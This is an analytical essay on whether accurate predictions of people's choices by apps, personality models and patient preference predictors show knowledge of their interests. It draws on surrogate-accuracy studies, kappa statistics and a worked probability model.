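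The doctor made a conditional forecast about what will happen to her patient if he smokes. He can check it against other evidence, and believing it doesn't make it true. The lunch app's forecast of what a customer will order, by contrast, comes true partly because he reads it. But this difference doesn't reliably separate good influence from bad. A newcomer who sees that the app predicts he will like the lasagna may sensibly take it as a hint that people like him enjoyed it. And a salesman can use conditional forecasts about someone's health to frighten him into a useless purchase.

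Withholding a forecast from some people at random shows how much of its success is foresight and how much is influence. Suppose a canteen shows 500 randomly chosen customers a forecast that 50 percent of them will order lasagna, and shows another 500 no forecast. In the first group 250 order lasagna, and in the second 100 do. The forecast is exactly right for the people who saw it, but 20 percent order lasagna without seeing it, so the other 30 points are the effect of the display.

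Records from a deployed app alone can't show whether its forecasts change what customers choose. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues compares one deployed predictor with another but leaves out the case where no predictor is deployed, so it can't define the effect of deployment. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove a related result in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. If an app always gives the same forecast to customers with the same history, then in general no amount of data from the app can separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the history.

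They also find three conditions under which the records are enough to estimate what a different forecast would have done, as long as the company has kept each forecast alongside what the person did. The first is that the forecasts contain some randomness. The second is that they come in a few steps, such as "likely" and "unlikely", so that customers just above and just below the cutoff are nearly identical but see different labels. The third, more technical, is that the predictor is more complex than the real relationship between people's histories and their choices. These conditions are less help in estimating what people would have done with no forecast at all, unless people treat a blank screen like some number they have seen.

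The group without forecasts should be one that has never received them. Someone who has read the app's percentages for a year may keep choosing lasagna out of habit after they are removed, just as people in the phone experiment kept using their apps less after the payments stopped. Including her in that group would make the display's effect look smaller than it was. What one group sees can also affect the other. Luo and colleagues note that their platform trains one system on everyone's behavior, so what it learned from users who saw the reminders may have changed the feeds of users who didn't. They think this made their estimates too low.

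In medicine, withholding a forecast can harm patients, but so can sharing it. Suppose a system forecasts death for 100 patients, their doctors withdraw treatment, and 95 die. The forecast appears highly accurate. If the system makes the same forecast for another 100 patients but their doctors don't see it, and only 60 die, then about 35 people in the first group died because their doctors acted on the forecast. Checking the first group alone would not have revealed this.

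The hospital comparison counts deaths, so it measures the harm as well as the influence. The canteen comparison counts only orders, so it would give the same 30 points even if the lasagna were good for people. To learn whether the display helped, the canteen would have to find out how the two groups felt in the afternoon, or how healthy they were a year later.

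## Whether accuracy supports a claim to know someone's interests

A company that withholds its forecasts from a random group of users can find out how much of its accuracy is foresight. Suppose a company does this and the forecasts hold up. Its system predicts what a woman will buy, watch and agree to better than her friends can, and better than she can. The company might conclude that it knows what is good for her and offer to make some of her decisions. Its reasoning would have three premises:

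1. The system forecasts her choices better than she or her friends do.
2. Whoever forecasts her choices best understands her best.
3. Whoever understands her best knows her interests best.

If all three are true, the system knows her interests better than she or her friends do.

### The case for the argument

Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, predicted people's personalities from their Facebook likes and compared the predictions with each person's answers to a personality questionnaire. The models' predictions correlated with those answers at 0.56, and judgments by Facebook friends at 0.49. Squared, these correlations mean that the models accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in how people described themselves, and the friends for 24 percent. Stanford News (2015) reported that only a spouse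 came close to the models' accuracy.

The models also predicted facts about people's lives, such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health, better than friends did. They predicted some of these better than people's own personality ratings did, which is probably the best evidence that a system can know something about a person that she doesn't know herself.

In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes using such abilities to help people reduce *internalities*, the costs they impose on their future selves. A shopper might buy a refrigerator that is $200 cheaper than another but uses $60 more in electricity a year, so that over twelve years it costs her $520 more. An AI "choice engine" could list the efficient model first and leave her free to buy the other one.

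The traditional liberal case for leaving such choices to the shopper is partly that she knows her own situation best, a point Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, credits John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek with emphasizing. A critic writing in Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* summarizes the challenge to this view as AI "knowing better", even about what she will want next year. If the argument from accuracy is sound, it removes one of the main reasons for letting people decide for themselves.

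Neither Youyou and colleagues nor Sunstein shows that accurate prediction supports a claim to know someone's interests. The personality study measured accuracy by how closely a judgment matched the person's own description of herself, so its main comparison can't show that a model knew her better than she knew herself. The predictions about people's lives avoid this problem, but a model that predicts how much someone drinks may have no information about how drinking benefits or harms her.

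The choice engine's advantage comes mostly from facts about refrigerators. A system that ranked models by what it predicted the shopper would buy would put the cheap one first. Sunstein also insists on a high degree of freedom of choice, because consumers care about different things. He warns that self-interested companies could use such engines to exploit people's biases. In *Brave New World?* (2025), he adds that an engine might take account of costs to other people, in which case its ranking would no longer reflect only what is good for the shopper.

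### Patients who cannot decide

Medicine is a better test of the argument, because hospitals often have to decide for people who can't decide for themselves. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

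The law in many countries has two standards for surrogates, the people who make decisions on a patient's behalf. Under *substituted judgment*, the surrogate tries to make the choice the patient would have made. Under *best interests*, the surrogate chooses what is best for the patient. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* describes the usual order, in which doctors follow written instructions if there are any, then substituted judgment, and turn to best interests when little is known about the patient's preferences. Some countries, including the United Kingdom, combine the standards.

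*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that the right decision is the one she would have made. Forecasts can help answer the question, but the claim needs a separate defense, usually that following the patient's wishes respects the person she was when she could still decide.

### How well relatives predict

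*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarizes sixteen studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Each patient said whether she would want treatments such as a ventilator in various imagined situations, and her surrogate separately predicted her answers. Surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than those the law would have appointed, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy. In several studies, physicians did worse than surrogates. Among the dementia studies listed in a table in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, agreement ranged from 33 to 100 percent, with a median of 71.

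Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 percent chance that she would be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 percent. Those scenarios were probably easier than average. Many gave no numerical odds, so the researchers had to apply the rule based on whether the description sounded hopeful.

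This result counts against the premise that the best forecaster understands a person best. The rule predicted as accurately as patients' families, but nobody would say that it understood the patients as well as their families did. It worked because most Americans want similar things in these situations.

Guessing the most common choice for everyone can be more accurate than asking each person's surrogate. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study in which 200 patients and their surrogates considered treatment for an imagined stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted the patient's answer 96 percent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" every time would have been right 97.5 percent of the time. Only one of the five patients who didn't want the drug had a surrogate who predicted this.

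Researchers correct for this with a statistic called *kappa*, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement to expect by chance:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

The surrogates also said "yes" 97.5 percent of the time. Surrogates and patients would therefore have agreed in about 95.1 percent of cases (0.975² + 0.025²) even if their answers had been unrelated. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, is therefore about 0.18. In a scenario about joining a clinical trial, it was −0.02, slightly worse than chance.

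A defender of the argument could define the best forecaster as one who also predicts unusual patients correctly, across many kinds of situation. That makes the premise more plausible, since such a forecaster would need to know much more about each person. But few tests measure this ability, and a forecaster can score well on average without it. Centaur, for example, predicted people's choices in experiments well, partly by relying on what they had just done.

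### Algorithms that predict patients' wishes

Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a *patient preference predictor* in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, their values and the treatments they would want in imagined situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of people like the patient to estimate what she would choose.

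Georg Starke and colleagues built the first machine-learning version, which they describe in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in health records, and the third added more about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best reached 70.6 percent.

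That supports the first premise for partners, but the predictions were still wrong for about three people in ten on a question of life and death. The accuracy figure is also hard to judge without knowing how many people wanted resuscitation. If 65 percent did, always predicting "yes" would be nearly as accurate.

Language models have reached a similar level in a more artificial test. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues created 50 synthetic patients from the answers of people who had had cancer. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices between treatments, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5 percent accuracy. With five examples, its accuracy was 53 percent, little better than chance.

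Earp and colleagues propose a more personal version, a language model further trained on a patient's own emails, health records and questionnaire answers, with her permission if possible. The model would predict what she would choose, how she would want others to decide for her, and how strongly she felt about each. Most women like S might refuse tube feeding, but her own writing could suggest that she would want it. The personal version is therefore meant for patients whose wishes a rule about the majority gets wrong.

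Nobody had tested the full proposal when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. As an example of the evidence such a predictor might find, the paper describes a 1990 email in which a man named John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate, like a friend's father after a stroke.

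Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that such evidence makes the predictor unnecessary, because the family can read the email in context themselves. Without such evidence, the predictor can only produce a plausible guess based on what other people want. This is a strong objection to treating the system's output as knowledge of John, but a weaker one to using the system as a search tool, since somebody has to find one email in thirty years of them. There may also be intermediate cases, in which many small remarks point the same way although none would settle the matter on its own.

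No one can directly check a forecast for a patient who can't answer. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that even if she recovers, she may not say what she would have said before. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well a method predicts what people say about imagined illnesses while they are well enough to be asked.

Those answers also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), fifteen people used an AI agent to plan their care, and nine revised at least one preference over five scenarios. Their views on lifestyle stayed stable, but their goals for care and trade-offs between pain and cost varied more. Some participants made changes to steer the agent, and the researchers suggest that the agent influenced participants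 too. So a patient's earlier statements imperfectly predict what she would want now, but without a later answer for comparison, no one can show that a system predicts it better.

### Her reasons and her family

Many critics accept that these predictors might be accurate but still object to them. Some argue that a decision made for a patient should draw only on reasons, values and evidence that she would have considered herself. That would exclude the fact that 80 percent of women her age refuse a treatment, because it was probably not one of her own reasons.

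Earp and colleagues reply that we don't require families to understand a patient's reasons. If a patient told her son last month that she would refuse dialysis, and he reports it without knowing why, most people would think he had done enough. Many patients can't explain their own preferences either. The reply succeeds against the demand that a surrogate understand her reasons. But the son is reporting her own decision, whereas a group statistic is drawn from other people's decisions and would be the same even if she had never made one.

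A prediction that is right for the wrong reasons can also become wrong when circumstances change. Earp and colleagues list insurance status among the facts a population-based predictor might use. Suppose uninsured people often say they would refuse long treatment because they fear leaving their families in debt. A predictor could then correctly forecast that an uninsured woman would refuse, but her reason would be the cost rather than her opinion of the treatment. If a charity offered to pay, she might accept the treatment. A doctor who knew only the forecast would have no reason to mention the charity.

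Some patients care who decides as well as what is decided. Earp and colleagues cite research in which 21.8 percent of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that relatives often don't know their wishes. Someone in that group might prefer her sister's mistaken guess to a machine's correct one. The obvious remedy is to ask people in advance and let them decline the predictor. Earp and colleagues hope that a personal predictor could also estimate how people who were never asked would have wanted others to decide, though it would be odd to rely on a predictor to find out whether someone would have objected to predictors.

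### From what she would choose to what is good for her

Even a correct forecast that rests on the patient's own reasons may not show what is good for her. The two legal standards exist because a patient's choice and her good can differ. That is a reason to doubt the last premise, that whoever understands her this well knows her interests best.

Suppose a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions for thirty years is unconscious and bleeding. Her atheist doctor and an elder of her church agree that she would refuse blood, and both understand why. The elder thinks refusing is best for her, while the doctor thinks she will lose thirty good years for nothing. If the doctor withholds blood, he does so out of respect for her decision and needn't believe it is good for her. More evidence about what she would choose couldn't resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on that.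 Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even a perfect record of a person's behavior doesn't settle what her goals are. In this case the doctor and the elder agree about her goals as well, and they still disagree about what is good for her.

Many relatives seem to distinguish between what a patient would choose and what is good for her. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, five of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed said they wouldn't use a predictor because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 percent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences. It also cites a review that found relatives predicted more accurately when researchers specifically told them to judge what the patient would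 choose. Some of the errors in the accuracy studies may therefore come from relatives who judged what would be good for the patient instead. A daughter who wrongly predicts that her father would accept an operation may still be right that he should accept it.

*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that preferences still matter under the best-interests standard. Having one's wishes followed may be part of a good life, and on a desire theory of welfare it is most of what makes a life good. So a forecast of what a patient would choose is evidence of her interests, and how strong that evidence is depends on how well her choices usually serve her.

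### When accuracy is evidence

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. A system forecasts which of two options a woman will choose, and it is right 90 percent of the time, whichever option she chooses. Before seeing the forecast, an analyst thinks each option is equally likely to be the better one for her. She faces three decisions:

- She has cycled to work by two routes for years and knows which suits the weather. She picks the better one 95 percent of the time.
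- She must choose between two towns to retire to, and has seen neither. She goes by the prettier brochure, which belongs to the better town half the time.
- A betting site sends her an offer at midnight, after she has been losing. She can take it or go to bed, and she makes the better choice 20 percent of the time.

Suppose the forecast is that she will take the river route. With probability 0.90 she does, and in that case the river route is better with probability 0.95. With probability 0.10 she takes the other, and the river route is better only if she has chosen badly, which has probability 0.05. The chance that the river route is better for her is therefore 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86. The same calculation for the other decisions gives:

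| Decision | Chance that she chooses well | Chance that the forecast option is better for her | The same, if the forecast were always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to work | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Town to retire to | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Midnight offer | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

If *a* is the accuracy of the forecast and *c* is the chance that she chooses well, the result is

0.5 + 2(*a* − 0.5)(*c* − 0.5).

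(This assumes that the forecast carries no information about her welfare beyond what it carries about her choice.) When *c* is 0.5, accuracy makes no difference. When *c* is below 0.5, a more accurate forecast is stronger evidence *against* the option it names. The company can estimate *a* from its records of her choices, but not *c*. Estimating *c* requires finding out how her choices turned out, for instance from her travel times or bank balance, and deciding what counts as turning out well.

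Her choice of route is good evidence of her interests because she knows both routes, isn't in a hurry when she decides, and has learned from arriving late or soaked. She also chooses without seeing the prediction, so its accuracy doesn't come from influencing her, whereas the lunch app's predictions were accurate because they influenced its customers.

The midnight offer involves both a lapse and manipulation. The betting company learns when she is least able to refuse and sends its offers then, which makes her behavior easier to predict and her choices worse for her. In such cases, her friends should worry when the company's predictions become more accurate.

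First-time choices can be predictable for reasons unrelated to how they will turn out. Life-changing choices may also change what the person values. Suppose a thirty-year-old climber has always said he would rather die than be paralyzed, and a system estimates a 90 percent chance that he would refuse life support after a paralyzing fall. If he survived, he might or might not be glad at thirty-five to be alive. His past choices are little evidence either way, because he made them before living with paralysis. Someone who wants to know his interests must also decide how much weight to give his view at thirty against his view at thirty-five.

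Most choices about end-of-life treatment fail these tests. People make them about situations they have never been in, often knowing little about the treatment, and get no feedback. A preference predictor's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what is good for a patient. The case for using a predictor is strongest for these decisions, but it depends on respect for what the patient would have chosen.

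### Knowing and deciding

Even someone who knows what is good for a person may have no right to act on it. A man may have excellent evidence that his sister's fiancé will make her miserable, and be correct, but he has no right to cancel the wedding. A doctor may know that a competent patient would be better off taking her tablets, but the patient still has the right to refuse them.

People can also have authority to decide without knowing much. Most American states choose a surrogate by how closely the person is related to the patient, and no one tests the surrogate's predictions first. If accuracy gave people authority, the rule that did a tenth of a percentage point better than the families should have replaced them. Earp and colleagues cite Hubbard and Greenblum, who argue that predictors should replace families if the predictors are more accurate and less biased. This would make sense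 if knowledge of the patient's wishes were the only reason to ask the family, but Shalowitz and colleagues give others, such as respect for the family's place in the patient's life and the comfort that deciding may bring them. They also raise the possibility that deciding is a burden, and a second opinion from a predictor might lighten it.

Twenty-one of the 26 surrogates in the interview study supported predictors, but a main theme was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. Some feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care. Even an accurate forecast could be used this way, and only someone with the authority to reject it can protect the patient.

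Sunstein's choice engines leave the final decision with the shopper, and he defends this by citing her autonomy and dignity as well as her knowledge. Autonomy and dignity would still be reasons to let her decide even if a machine could identify what suits her more accurately than she can. The Cosmos Institute critic thinks the engine's "greatest danger is that it works". For example, a shopper might accept its first suggestion every time because it is usually good. She would keep the right to choose but get little practice at it, and her purchases would show less and less about what suits her.
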